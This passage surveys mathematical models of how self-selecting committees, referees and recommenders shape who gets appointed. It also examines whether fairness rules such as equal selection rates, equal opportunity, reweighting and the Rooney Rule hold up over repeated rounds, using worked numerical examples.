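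The guarantee holds only if the committee knows in advance how many people it will hire, that number is large, and the starting weights are small, at most on the order of the number's logarithm. The bias must also change gradually with a group's share and follow the same formula for every group. When the number of hires is unknown, the usual solution is to restart the algorithm with a doubled target, but this fails here because the bias carries over from all earlier hires. The theorem supports the principle of taking turns, but few institutions could follow the schedule in its proof. For 10,000 planned hires, the first round alone takes more than 2,300 people from each group, far more than most rosters add in decades.

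Faw and colleagues name two further limits of their model. The committee grows forever, whereas real committees have a bounded size. The model also assumes that some groups are better than others, which is harmless if the groups are skill sets but problematic if they are defined by a sensitive attribute. The algorithm takes turns hiring from different groups to find the best one, eliminates the others, and ends by hiring from the best group alone. An institution that wants a lasting mix of evaluators would have to keep taking turns without eliminating any group.

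### Groups that vote in their own members

In Faw and colleagues' model, the committee's makeup affects only how candidates look. In *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2018), each member has a vote. Everyone has a position between 0 and 1, which could represent how theoretical or applied their research is. At each step, two candidates appear at random positions and every member votes for the nearer one.

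Under majority rule, the winner is the candidate closer to the median member. Alon and colleagues prove that the median approaches ½ from any starting group, and that the members' positions approach a triangular distribution with density 4*x* up to ½ and 4 − 4*x* above it. When the median is at ½, a candidate at *x* below ½ wins if the rival is further from the centre, either below *x* or above 1 − *x*, which happens with probability 2*x*. Either of the two candidates could be the one at *x*, so the density is twice that, or 4*x*. In the limit, three quarters of the members come from the middle half of the range. The outermost tenths of the range supply 20% of the candidates but only 4% of the members.

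The median approaches the centre extremely slowly. In an example from Alon and colleagues, a group of about 500 has its median at 0.25. By their formula, the group must grow to roughly 220,000 members before the median reaches 0.4. The founders' positions make no difference in the limit, but they would matter throughout the lifetime of any real panel.

In this model, a unanimity rule admits only extremes, though one might expect it to make the group more uniform. All members agree only if the candidates' midpoint lies outside the members' range, so both candidates must be near the same end. If the members run from 0.2 to 0.9, only candidates below 0.4 or above 0.8 can get in. Some of these newcomers widen the members' range, which leaves later candidates less room to qualify. This happens quickly, and after *t* steps newcomers lie within a distance of order 1/√*t* from one end or the other.

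A founder's veto can backfire in a similar way. Suppose a founder at position 1 considers only the candidate nearer to 1, who also needs votes from more than half the group. The group ends up admitting only people near 0, because the founder's candidate wins enough votes only when the midpoint between the two candidates is low. Both candidates are then far from the founder, and each such admission moves the group further from the founder. If the required share is less than half, the group settles into a spread of positions that peaks on the founder's side of the centre.

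Committees of fixed size replace members instead of adding them. Suppose five members hold positions 1 to 5 on an unlimited scale, and a contender at 6 challenges the member at 1. The members at 4 and 5 prefer the contender. They are half of the four remaining members, which is enough under the majority rule that Alon and colleagues use. A contender at 7 can then replace the member at 2, and so on without end. If replacement requires one more vote, the committee can drift only a limited distance. Under unanimity, no newcomer can be further outside the original range than that range is wide. Above a threshold of about three quarters of the votes, some committees contain a member who can never be replaced, such as a lone moderate between two distant camps.

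*Phase transitions in growing groups* (Fenoaltea, Meng and colleagues, 2021) models evaluators who make mistakes. The founders are all of one type, and candidates of two types arrive in equal numbers. Evaluators try to approve their own type and reject the other, but err with a fixed probability. If one randomly chosen member judges each candidate, any error rate above zero eventually leads to an even mix of types, though this can take a long time. With a single founder and a 10% error rate, the founder's type still makes up about 63% of the group when it reaches 1,000 members.

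If two members must both approve, the founders' type settles at 98% of members with the same error rate. At the start, a candidate of the other type gets in only if both evaluators make a mistake, which happens 1% of the time, while a candidate of the founders' type gets in 81% of the time. When *m* evaluators must agree, the founders' type keeps its majority permanently whenever the error rate η is below ½ − 1/(2*m*), which is 25% for two evaluators and 33% for three.

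The founders' type can stay dominant even if most candidates are of the other type. In the formula of Fenoaltea and colleagues, if the founders' type makes up 40% of candidates, it keeps 97% of the places with two evaluators and a 10% error rate. Above a critical error rate, its share drops abruptly to less than half. Fenoaltea and colleagues also tried choosing evaluators in proportion to the admissions they had already taken part in, which is a form of record feedback. The group approached the same final mix, but more slowly, because early members kept more influence.

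Unanimity preserves the founders' type in Fenoaltea and colleagues' model, whereas it drives the group to the extremes in Alon and colleagues' model. The difference is that a small panel votes yes or no on one candidate, instead of the whole membership comparing two. A journal that requires two or three favourable reviews to publish a paper is closer to the small panel.

### Referees who favour research like their own

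In *Self-image Bias and Lost Talent* (2026, first released as a working paper in December 2020), Siniscalchi and Veronesi ask why women remain a minority in academic economics. In their model, newcomers arrive in equal numbers from two groups, M and F, with the same spread of ability. Each newcomer has a research type. Some types are slightly more common in M, and other, equally productive types are slightly more common in F.

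In Siniscalchi and Veronesi's model, a referee accepts a newcomer if the newcomer's research is sound and of the same type as the referee's own. The newcomer then replaces a randomly chosen established researcher and becomes a referee. Siniscalchi and Veronesi call the referees' habit *self-image bias*, the tendency to give more weight to strengths one has oneself, which the psychologist Pawel Lewicki described in 1983.

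A version with two types, X and Y, shows how the model works. Suppose that 60% of M newcomers are of type X and 40% of type Y, and that the proportions are reversed in F. The first referees come from M, so 60% of them are of type X. If each group submits 100 sound papers, the expected results are:

| Type of paper | Submitted by M | Accepted from M | Submitted by F | Accepted from F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
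| X (60% chance of a matching referee) | 60 | 36 | 40 | 24 |
| Y (40% chance of a matching referee) | 40 | 16 | 60 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 100 | 48 |

The accepted authors include 60 of type X and 40 of type Y, the same mix as the referees who chose them. Every later round therefore gives the same result, so the gap between the types persists.

Half of the accepted F authors are of type X, although only 40% of F newcomers are. As referees, these type-X women accept 60% of sound papers from M and 40% from F, as type-X men do. Because selection has made accepted F authors half X and half Y, they favour neither group overall. If they were typical of F newcomers, they would accept 52% of sound papers from F and 48% from M, which would offset some of the men's bias. Adding members of the smaller group to a panel may therefore offset less bias than expected if the old panel chose them.

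Onuchic's survey, *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2023), describes two traditional explanations of discrimination, that employers prefer one group (taste-based) or that they treat group membership as a clue to ability (statistical). Neither explanation fits Siniscalchi and Veronesi's referees, who ignore group membership and can see whether the work is sound, so removing authors' names would change nothing.

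A gap of 52 to 48 is small, but it grows when referees judge many characteristics at once. Siniscalchi and Veronesi use ten, five more common in group M and five more common in group F. Each occurs in 57% of one group and 43% of the other, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small. These differences multiply, so a researcher with all five strengths more common in M and none of those more common in F is about 20 times as common in M as in F. F's share of referees starts at 10% and rises at first, because the early referees still include many types, and anyone measuring it then would forecast equality. It later falls back to about 20% as the types more common in F die out.

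In reality, women have made up about 24% of assistant professors in the top 20 US economics departments since 1994, with a small rise to 28% in 2024. The resemblance supports the model only weakly, because the model is sensitive to its settings. In the calibration, the most productive type is five times as productive as the least. By Siniscalchi and Veronesi's formula, if the ratio were above about 5.5, researchers with all ten strengths would take over and the groups would become equal. With eight characteristics instead of ten, the threshold drops to about 3.3, so a ratio of five would lead to equality. Siniscalchi and Veronesi found no studies that measure differences between men and women across many such traits at once. They also call it a stark assumption that referees accept only their own exact type, and they relax it in an appendix.

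In the model, advisers come from the established population and teach newcomers to resemble them. This mentoring raises F's share, but in the simulation the strengths more common in F disappear. Candidates who rewrite their CVs to suit an AI recommender might cause a similar loss. Siniscalchi and Veronesi suggest including young researchers among the referees and telling referees to judge fewer aspects of a paper. In the 2020 version of *Self-image Bias and Lost Talent*, affirmative action reduced both the imbalance and the loss of talent.

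### When the most prolific authors do the most reviewing

In Siniscalchi and Veronesi's model, all referees have the same workload, but several large machine-learning conferences now ask people who submit more papers to review more, a policy called reciprocal reviewing. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* simulates this policy.

The simulation has 100 scientists. Five prolific scientists submit an average of 20 papers each per round, and the other 95 submit two each. Three reviewers score each paper, and the best-scoring quarter is accepted. A scientist who submits *k* papers has a reviewing weight of 1 + ρ*k*, multiplied by a measure of how well the topic fits. The simulation ran for 120 rounds with the reciprocity ρ set to 0, 3 and 15, with 25 repetitions of each setting. Stronger reciprocity made scientists' research interests converge faster and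 clustered the accepted papers more tightly around the tastes of the prolific five.

Before the adjustment for topic, the five have 5% of the total reviewing weight at ρ = 0, 31% at ρ = 3 and 34% at ρ = 15. They also write 34% of the papers, so even at the strongest setting their share of the reviewing only matches their share of the submissions. Many people would consider that division fair, but it still narrows the field.

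Two choices in the set-up favour this result. First, the prolific five start with almost identical interests, while everyone else's are widely scattered. If the five had disagreed with one another, their extra reviews would not all have pulled in one direction. Second, acceptance depends almost entirely on reviewers' taste and random noise. A paper loses points for its distance from the reviewer's taste. It also loses points for its distance from the author's own expertise, which represents low quality, but at less than a seventh of the rate. Authors in the simulation rarely stray from their expertise, so the deduction for quality averages 0.004 points, while the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.3.

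The researchers describe the model as stylised and hand-tuned, and present it as an "illustrative existence proof", not a prediction. They used simulation because the policy is too recent for a causal study and coincided with the arrival of large language models, which changed the field in many other ways.

### Which results need biased evaluators

All the models so far give evaluators some preference for their own kind. The table shows what happens if that preference is removed.

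| Model | Preference | Outcome without it |
|---|---|---|
| Faw and colleagues | Ratings rise with a group's share of the committee | Standard algorithms find the better group |
| Alon and colleagues | Members vote for the nearer candidate | With random votes, the group mirrors the candidates |
| Fenoaltea and colleagues | Evaluators approve their own type | With random decisions, the group mirrors the candidates |
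| Siniscalchi and Veronesi | Referees accept only their own research type | M and F reach equal numbers from any start |
| Reciprocal reviewing | Scores fall with distance from the reviewer's taste | It no longer matters who reviews |

Unequal numbers alone therefore do not cause a lasting imbalance in any of these models. If unbiased referees replaced 5% of their number each year from balanced groups of newcomers, an initial gap would halve in about 14 years. But when all referees favour their own group, unequal numbers give the larger group an advantage. If the first referees in the X and Y example had been evenly divided, each group would have had 50 papers accepted, even though every referee was as biased as before. Measuring how strongly real reviewers favour their own group requires journal and funder records.

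An evaluating class can also close itself off without any such preference. In Skinner (2019), in *First-order transition in a model of prestige bias*, candidates have a fixed ability and take an unbiased but imprecise exam in every round. Evaluators put the 5% with the highest estimated ability into a prestige class. From the second round on, they combine each exam score with what they expect of the candidate's class:

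estimated ability = (*w*² × class average + *v* × exam score) / (*w*² + *v*).

Here *w*² is the variance of the exam's errors, and *v* is how much the evaluators think ability varies within the class. If they learn everyone's true ability after each round, *v* stays accurate. If they have only their own earlier estimates, *v* shrinks, because averaging with the class mean has already pulled those estimates together. The evaluators mistake the narrowing they caused for evidence that members of a class have similar abilities, so they give the next exam less weight.

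Suppose that true ability within a class has a variance of 1 and the exam's errors have a variance of 0.5. If the evaluators start with the right value of *v*, the score counts for 67% of the estimate at first, 27% in the sixth such round and 2% in the ninth. In a simplified version of the model, Skinner shows that this collapse occurs whenever *w* exceeds the standard deviation of ability divided by √3, that is, whenever less than three quarters of the variation in scores within a class reflects real ability. After the collapse, nobody can enter or leave the prestige class. A more precise exam or fresh evidence about people's actual performance would prevent it.

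### When a recommender draws up the shortlist

A recommender that uses its own earlier scores as inputs, with no new evidence, is in the same position as Skinner's evaluators. One that learns from committee ratings has a different problem, because the perceived merit it learns already includes the effect of each group's share. A system trained on past appointments, like the one in *OmniReview*, could have a similar problem. If past reviewers share a style of research, the system may act like a referee with self-image bias, even without information about anyone's group.

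A shortlist also means that a candidate needs two approvals instead of one. In Fenoaltea and colleagues' model, if a single editor judges each candidate and errs 10% of the time, the eventual result is an even mix of types. If a recommender that has learned the same preferences screens candidates first and makes its own independent errors, the founders' type settles at 98%. The effect would be weaker if the recommender and the editor tended to make the same mistakes, and would disappear if they always did.

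Greater consistency can also do harm. In this model, an evaluator errs by failing to favour their own type. With two evaluators who each err 30% of the time, the group ends up evenly mixed. If software cut the error rate to 20%, the founders' type would keep 87% of the places, because a tool that makes biased judgments more reliable reduces the errors that let other people in.

Whoever controls the shortlist can also shift a committee that votes freely. Alon and colleagues' results for fixed-size committees assume that an adversary picks the contenders and the members they challenge. In the example with positions 1 to 5, the challenged member is soon always the longest-serving one, so ordinary fixed terms would produce the same sequence. A recommender that always proposed someone just outside the committee's current range of positions could move it to any position, with each vote valid. Requiring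 one vote more than a majority would limit the drift.

Software could also make it easy to take turns by giving each group the same number of places on shortlists. But Faw and colleagues' result depends on who is hired. If the committee passes over the same group every time, that group's share of past hires still falls, and so does its perceived merit. To get the benefit, an institution would have to rotate some of the appointments, for instance by assigning routine cases in turn and letting the parties choose freely in the rest.

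## Whether fairness rules hold over repeated rounds

A *fairness constraint* is a rule an institution imposes on a selection system, such as appointing the same share of men and women. Computer scientists designed most of these rules for a single round of decisions. Over many rounds, appointments change people's records, their skills and their willingness to stay in the pool, so the gap between groups can grow even if the institution obeys the rule every year. Most models of this problem describe bank loans or hiring, and their results apply to evaluators only where appointing them works in a similar way.

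### What the rules require and where they act

Suppose an institution has 20 cases to assign and two groups of 100 arbitrators. In group A, 60 arbitrators would handle a case well, and in group B 40 would. Three common rules would have different effects:

- *Equal selection rates*, also called demographic parity, means appointing the same share of each group, which here is ten people from each.
- *Equal opportunity* means appointing the same share of the people who would do well. If the institution could recognise them all, it would appoint 12 from A and 8 from B, or 20% of the good arbitrators in each group.
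- *A minimum number on the shortlist* might mean at least one member of B among every five names. The institution could comply and still appoint nobody from B.

| Where the rule acts | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A penalty in training if the model is less accurate for one group | Who reaches the shortlist |
| Shortlist | At least one member of B in every five names | Who gets the case |
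| Appointment | Equal selection rates or equal opportunity | How appointees perform and whether they stay |
| Pool | A second route onto the roster, such as FMCS's training course | How the system ranks the people who enter |

An institution can check selection rates and shortlists by counting names. Equal opportunity is harder to check because nobody knows how many of the arbitrators who were passed over would have done well, a problem known as selective labels.

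### When extra appointments help a group and when they harm it

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model one round of lending. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it, so a loan can harm the person who gets it. The change in a group's average score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank selects someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score for a person it selects. A positive Δμ means that the group improves, zero means that it stagnates, and a negative value means what Liu and colleagues call active harm.

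Exam graders can illustrate the same formula. Suppose good marking raises a grader's rating by one point and bad marking lowers it by two. A grader who marks well with probability *p* gains 3*p* − 2 points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. Group B has 100 graders, of whom 20 mark well 90% of the time, 20 mark well 75% of the time and 60 mark well half the time. Without a fairness rule, the exam board appoints only people with at least an 80% chance of marking well.

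| Graders appointed from B, best first | Total change in B's ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +14 | The board's own choice |
| 40 | +19 | The best outcome for B |
| 50 | +14 | No better than without a rule |
| 78 | 0 | Stagnation |
| 90 | −6 | Active harm |

A rule that raised the board's appointments from 20 to 40 would help group B, but one that raised them to 90 would lower the ratings of the group it was meant to protect. Without a rule, the board cannot cause active harm in this model, because Liu and colleagues assume an institution cautious enough to select only people who gain on average from being selected.

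Under equal selection rates, the result depends partly on the size of the group. A board that would otherwise appoint 20% of B and 90% of A has to choose a single rate in between. Lowering the rate for A loses more good graders when A is large, so the smaller B is, the closer the common rate comes to 90%. The danger of overshooting is therefore greatest for small minorities, provided that the board would otherwise appoint a much larger share of A.

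Equal opportunity can overshoot too, but it is often more cautious. Liu and colleagues show that when B's scores are distributed like A's but shifted lower, equal selection rates sometimes cause active harm where equal opportunity does not. Equal opportunity can also lead the board to appoint too few people from B. Suppose B has ten excellent graders and 90 very weak ones, while A has many middling graders whom the board rejects although most would do well. The board already appoints nearly all of B's good graders but only some of A's, so it could satisfy the rule by appointing fewer from B. Equal selection rates never have this effect when the board already appoints a smaller share of B.

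Both rules can help more if the institution underestimates the protected group, because it then starts out appointing too few people from that group. Affinity bias could cause such an underestimate, so the case for a fairness rule is stronger for a biased committee than for the accurate bank in the basic model.

The harmful end of the curve, where more selections lower a group's scores, depends on failures being visible. A default appears on a credit report, but few people learn that a journal reviewer wrote a careless report, and the appointment still lengthens the reviewer's record. If every appointment improved the record, more appointments would always raise the group's scores, whether or not its members judged well. The lending model fits exam graders better than journal reviewers, because exam boards often re-mark samples of graders' work. However, rejection does no harm in the model,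 whereas a grader who is given no scripts to mark may lose practice or leave.

Liu and colleagues suggest that an institution directly maximise the group's improvement, subject to a limit on its own loss, instead of equalising rates. In the example, the board would appoint 40 graders from B if the resulting loss stayed within that limit. The board would need to predict how an appointment changes a person's prospects, which is much harder than counting appointments.

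### Whether a group becomes better qualified in the long run

A single round does not show where a group ends up. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) models how the share of qualified people in each group changes over many rounds. In each round, an institution sees imperfect signs of whether people are qualified and appoints those who score above a cut-off. Each person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now and whether they were appointed.

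An appointment can have two opposite effects. It may give people practice, contacts or encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the *leg-up* effect. It may also make them complacent, which they call *lack of motivation*. If α is the share of a group that is qualified now, the share in the next round is

α′ = (1 − α)*g*₀ + α*g*₁,

where *g*₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified and *g*₁ is the chance that a qualified person remains so. The share stops changing at *g*₀/(*g*₀ + 1 − *g*₁).

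The table uses invented numbers to show how much the direction of the effect matters. With few appointments, the institution appoints 50% of a group's qualified members and 10% of its unqualified ones. A fairness rule raises these figures to 80% and 30%. The cut-offs stay fixed for simplicity, although in the full model they change with the share of the group that is qualified.

| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
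|---|---|---|
| Chance of being qualified next round if unqualified and passed over | 10% | 30% |
| If unqualified and appointed | 30% | 10% |
| If qualified and passed over | 60% | 90% |
| If qualified and appointed | 90% | 60% |
| Long-run share qualified with few appointments | 32% | 53% |
| Long-run share qualified with more appointments | 50% | 41% |

For instance, in the first column with few appointments, *g*₀ is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12% and *g*₁ is 75%, so the share is 12/37, or 32%. The same rule raises this share by 18 percentage points if appointments develop people and lowers it by about 11 points if they make people complacent.

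Zhang and colleagues derive the long-run effect of equal selection rates and equal opportunity in three situations, assuming that each system has only one possible resting point:

- If the groups respond differently to decisions, but equally qualified people look the same on paper, both rules narrow the gap under the leg-up effect and fail to narrow it, or widen it, under lack of motivation. The group that was behind stays behind in either case.
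- If the groups respond identically, but unqualified members of B look worse on paper than unqualified members of A, equal opportunity narrows the gap. Equal selection rates either narrow it or put A behind. This result requires the leg-up effect and a large enough benefit from good appointments.
- If the groups would have become equal without any rule, but their members look different on paper, either rule makes them unequal.

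The researchers also ran simulations based on American credit scores, with invented figures for how borrowers respond to decisions. Under the leg-up effect, equal selection rates generally brought Black and white borrowers' repayment rates closer together than equal opportunity did. A second set of simulations used data on reoffending and tried 125 sets of responses in which the lack-of-motivation pattern held. In 29% of them, the rates swung back and forth instead of settling.

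The leg-up effect seems more plausible for evaluators, since arbitrators learn by arbitrating. In the British grant study, women who won early funding later improved more than women who did not, which also suggests a leg-up effect. But a grader with a guaranteed contract may stop preparing for the annual training session, and no study has measured the model's four chances for evaluators. In the model, raising any of the four always increases the share of a group that is qualified. So when an institution does not know which effect is stronger, offering training and feedback, including to people who were passed over, is safer than relying on a selection rule.

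### How a badly served group disappears from the pool

Zhang and colleagues keep the size of each group fixed. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) include participation feedback, meaning that people can leave if a model serves them badly. In one example, group A starts with 70% of the pool and group B with 30%. A single model has to predict a value that is 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B.

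At a journal, this value might describe the kind of paper that reviewers want, from 0 for purely applied to 1 for purely theoretical. The prediction with the least squared error is the average across the pool, which equals A's share, so the first prediction is 0.7. Its squared error is 0.09 for A and 0.49 for B. In each round, A's share of the pool grows by a tenth of the difference between the two errors, so it grows by 0.04 in the first round.

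| Round | A's share of the pool |
|---|---|
| Start | 70% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 5 | 99.8% |

The amount by which A's share exceeds one half grows by 20% every round. An evenly divided pool would stay even, but a group that started with 51% would make up the whole pool after 22 rounds. In the models of evaluators who choose their successors, unequal numbers caused no lasting imbalance unless evaluators favoured their own kind. Here unequal numbers cause a lasting imbalance without such favouritism, because one model has to serve both groups and fits the larger one better.

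Retraining settles down in this example with only A left in the pool. The final model is performatively stable and makes no errors, because everyone it served badly has left, so an audit of its accuracy would find nothing wrong.

### Why common remedies can unsettle retraining

A developer could add a penalty for unequal errors to the training objective, or give the worse-served group more weight. Either can work well on fixed data, but Jin and colleagues show that both can break the conditions under which repeated retraining converges.

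Their example of a penalty uses two equal groups and a model with one parameter, θ. The group errors are (1 + θ)² and (1 − 2θ)². Both equal 1 at θ = 0 and 9 at θ = 2. A penalty on the difference is zero at both points, even though the model is much worse for both groups at θ = 2. The penalty is positive between those points, so a strong enough penalty puts a hump in the error curve. The retraining theorem's guarantee then no longer applies, because it requires a bowl-shaped curve.

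Reweighting can fail by overcorrecting. In a second example, A's ideal prediction is 1 and B's is −1, and A's share of the pool is (1 + θ)/2. Group A starts with 40% of the pool, so the developer gives it a weight of 60%, and the model moves to θ = 0.2. This attracts members of A until they make up 60% of the pool, while B is served worse. The developer then gives B a weight of 60%, so the model moves to −0.2 and A falls back to 40%. The cycle never ends because each correction is based on the shares from the previous round and changes the shares in the next.

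Jin and colleagues propose penalising the square of each group's error instead of the difference between groups. This gives large errors disproportionate weight and keeps the loss function convex. A second version squares each individual's error, so it needs no information about group membership. A third method sets each group's weight by multiplying the group's share by 1 + ρ × (its error in the previous round), where ρ controls the strength of the correction.

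With these methods, retraining converges if ε(1 + β̃/γ) < 1. This is the condition for rosters with a memory, except that a larger number, β̃, replaces the smoothness β. For the two penalties, β̃ is (2ρℓ + 1)β, where ℓ is the largest possible error. If β and γ are equal and ℓ is 1, a penalty of ρ = 0.5 lowers the limit on the feedback strength ε from one half to one third, and ρ = 1 lowers it to one quarter. A stronger correction therefore requires weaker feedback to guarantee that retraining converges.

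In simulations with artificial data and credit records, all three methods reduced the gap in errors and kept the smaller group larger than ordinary retraining did. They also helped in a test with handwritten digits, which violated the theorem's conditions, but some of those runs were unstable. The simulations with artificial data and digits guaranteed each group a minimum share of the pool.

In the 70:30 example, a squared-error penalty with ρ = 1 lowers the first prediction from 0.7 to about 0.63, and A's share rises to 72.5% instead of 74%. But the prediction stays above one half as long as A is the larger group, so A still takes over, only more slowly. To keep B in the pool, the journal would have to guarantee B's members some work or predict each group's preferences separately.

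### A minimum number on the shortlist

The best-known shortlist rule is the Rooney Rule in American football. Since 2003, it has required National Football League teams to interview at least one candidate from an underrepresented group for head coach, and in 2020 the league raised the minimum to two. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (Celis, Hays and colleagues, 2020) studies whether such a rule can reduce selectors' bias over time.

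In the model, a panel picks *k* people from *n* candidates. It sees the true value of most candidates but multiplies the value of underrepresented candidates by a bias factor β between 0 and 1, where 1 means no bias. After choosing, it learns the true value of everyone it picked. The expected bias factor is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after each round the panel multiplies *a* by the ratio of the whole selection's true value to its perceived value.

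Suppose *a* and *b* are both 2, so the expected factor is 0.5, and the panel picks five people who are each worth 80. If one of them is from the underrepresented group and the panel's bias factor in that round is 0.5, the panel expects a total of 360 but gets 400. It then multiplies *a* by 400/360, which raises the expected factor to 0.53. If the panel picks nobody from that group, it gets the total it expected, and the expected factor stays at 0.5.

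Celis and colleagues prove that with the shortlist rule, bias falls at a rate that depends on the length of the shortlist and the share of underrepresented candidates, but not on the number of candidates, *n*. Without the rule, if candidates' true values are spread evenly over a range, the rate is at most proportional to (ln *n*)/*n*. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 lowers this maximum rate about fiftyfold, because a biased panel can then fill its list with excellent candidates from the majority. Software that searches a much larger pool of reviewers could therefore make a shortlist rule more valuable.

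The model optimistically assumes that both groups have the same spread of true value, that the panel measures this value without error, and that the panel's bias can shrink but never grow. If the number of candidates stays fixed, the bias eventually disappears even without the rule. The rule only speeds this up, though for a large pool it could do so by many years.

Celis and colleagues also tested the idea on 76 people recruited online. In each of 25 rounds, participants picked ten of 100 coloured tiles and earned a bonus based on the tiles' true value. Half the tiles were blue, and the screen showed them at about two thirds of their true value. After each round, participants saw the true values of the tiles they had picked. Thirty-nine participants, chosen at random, had to pick at least one blue tile every round.

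In the last 15 rounds, people under the rule picked an average of 4.0 blue tiles, or 3.0 without the compulsory one, and the others picked 2.5. Subtracting a full tile probably understates the effect, since many participants would have picked at least one anyway. The ideal average was five, so the rule brought people closer to it.

The rule did not improve participants' selections. Those under the rule achieved 87% of the value available to someone who knew the bias exactly, compared with 89% for the others. If participants had learned to correct the displayed numbers, they should have scored higher. They may instead have taken the rule as a hint to pick more blue tiles without learning which ones were good. The bias was also in the displayed numbers, not in participants' own minds, so the experiment cannot show that a rule changes prejudice.

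How well the model applies to evaluators depends mainly on what shortlisting reveals about a candidate. A football team can learn about a coach it interviews but doesn't hire, whereas a journal editor learns nothing about a reviewer who is shortlisted but not invited. To learn as the model assumes, the journal would have to apply the minimum to appointments rather than to shortlists, or ask shortlisted candidates for work it can assess, such as a trial report.

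### Rules that an institution could later drop

Hu and Chen (2018) model a labour market with a temporary stage and a permanent one. According to Liu and colleagues, requiring equal selection rates in the temporary market provably leads to an equitable long-run outcome in the permanent one. An arbitral institution could try something similar by requiring equal selection rates for small claims and letting parties choose freely in larger cases.

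A fairness rule can have a permanent effect after it ends only if the system can settle in more than one state. If there is only one such state, as Zhang and colleagues assume, a system that settles will return to it after the rule ends, and the old gap will come back. If early luck determines which of several states the system settles in, as it did for Adams, Brandt and Chen, a few years of taking turns could change the outcome permanently. An institution that cannot tell which case applies should keep measuring the gap after it drops a rule.

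A temporary rule could also resolve a conflict between definitions of fairness. In the example with 60 good arbitrators in A and 40 in B, suppose a system appoints 80% of the good ones and 20% of the others in each group. It treats equally able people alike, but 86% of its appointees from A do well (48 of 56), compared with 73% of those from B (32 of 44). Two theorems from 2016 and 2017, by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, show that a system can equalise both the appointment rates for equally able people and the success rates of appointees only if it predicts perfectly or the groups are equally likely to do well.

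Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, propose making the groups equally likely to do well. In their model, an employer sets a hiring policy, and workers respond by deciding how much to invest in their skills. This approach fails with a single test score. To close the gap, the employer has to offer the weaker group a stronger incentive, which means a different cut-off, but equal error rates require the same cut-off for both groups.

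Suppose an employer assesses many skills, some that workers can improve and some that they cannot. The employer can use the weights on the improvable skills to influence how much each group trains, and then use the weights on the fixed skills to equalise errors between the groups. Somerstep and colleagues prove that a wide range of policies can do this if the groups differ either in their starting skills or in the cost of improving them. Their proof does not cover groups that differ in both, although they give a numerical example in which such a policy still works.

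The employer has to know how workers will respond, and workers have to know what the employer rewards. Few arbitrators could adjust their training to a recommender whose weights they cannot see. The policy also gives the same skill different weight for different groups, which may be unlawful in some places.

### When a fairer rule also serves the institution

Giving fairness more weight can turn out better for both an institution and the people it judges, once one round of decisions has changed the population. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares policies that give fairness a weight between 0 and 1, each of which is the best compromise on the original data. Institutions often assume that fairness leaves them worse off, and the paper examines when this stops being true after the population changes.

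Suppose a good appointment is worth 1 to an institution and a bad one is worth −5. The institution breaks even on a candidate with a five in six chance of doing well, or about 83%. Appointing a candidate with an 82% chance therefore has an expected value of −0.08. If a good first case raises her chance to 90%, her second appointment is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the first case goes badly, the institution does not appoint her again. The second round therefore has an expected value of 0.82 × 0.4, or about 0.33, which is more than the expected loss from the first.

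Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, because of this kind of gain, small fairness weights are a poor choice for everyone if the rule aims to help the worse-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate. A rule that aims to equalise the groups may also make acceptance harder for the better-off group, which then loses the same future gains. In that case, the fairer policy is better only if the improvement in one group outweighs the loss in the other.

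In the simulations with American credit scores, a default cost borrowers 150 points. Under the rule that helps the worse-off group, when repayment earned 37.5 points, policies with a fairness weight below about 0.09 did worse on both counts than some fairer policy. That threshold rose to 0.19 when repayment earned 75 points and to 0.27 when it earned 150. When repayment earned 75 points, the equalising rule set a stricter standard for white applicants, who were 88% of the sample, and the bank did best by giving fairness no weight.

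The gain comes from giving more people a first chance, so a far-sighted institution could get much of it by lowering its appointment threshold for everyone. The gain also depends on the first case making the person better at the job. In the model, a higher score always means a higher chance of doing well. But if the appointment only lengthens a CV, the institution will overrate its second-round candidates and the gain will disappear.

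Valdrighi and colleagues also describe a case in which a lender's accuracy improved while applicants became less qualified. They simulated borrowers whose scores could fall after a default but never rise, and a lender that wanted accurate decisions instead of profit. Lending to more Black applicants improved the lender's accuracy because many defaulted, their scores dropped, and the lender could then correctly reject them. An institution that judges a fairness rule by its recommender's accuracy could mistake a similar decline for success. The analysis covers a single round, and Valdrighi and colleagues leave longer sequences to future work.

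### Testing a rule's delayed effects on past appointments

All these results depend on how an appointment changes a person, which most institutions do not know. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, estimate the effects of a new model from records of an old one. For example, an exam board might require that the average rating of group B graders in two years be no lower than it is now. The algorithm uses half the data to find a candidate model and the other half to test it. If the test does not show with enough confidence that the model meets the requirement, the algorithm returns no model. The user sets the maximum probability of approving a model that does not meet the requirement.

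The test weights each past case by the probability that the new system would make the same decision, divided by the probability that the old system would make it. If the old system had a 20% chance of appointing a grader and the new one has a 40% chance, her later rating counts double. The calculation is impossible if the old system never appointed people like her. A new system can therefore be tested on records from a recommender that chooses partly at random, but not on records from one that always picks the top name.

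The guarantee also assumes that the world has not changed since the board collected the data, which is a strong assumption for effects that take years to appear. And it assumes that an appointment affects a person in the same way whichever model recommended it. The second assumption would fail if employers valued a first appointment less once many more graders had one.

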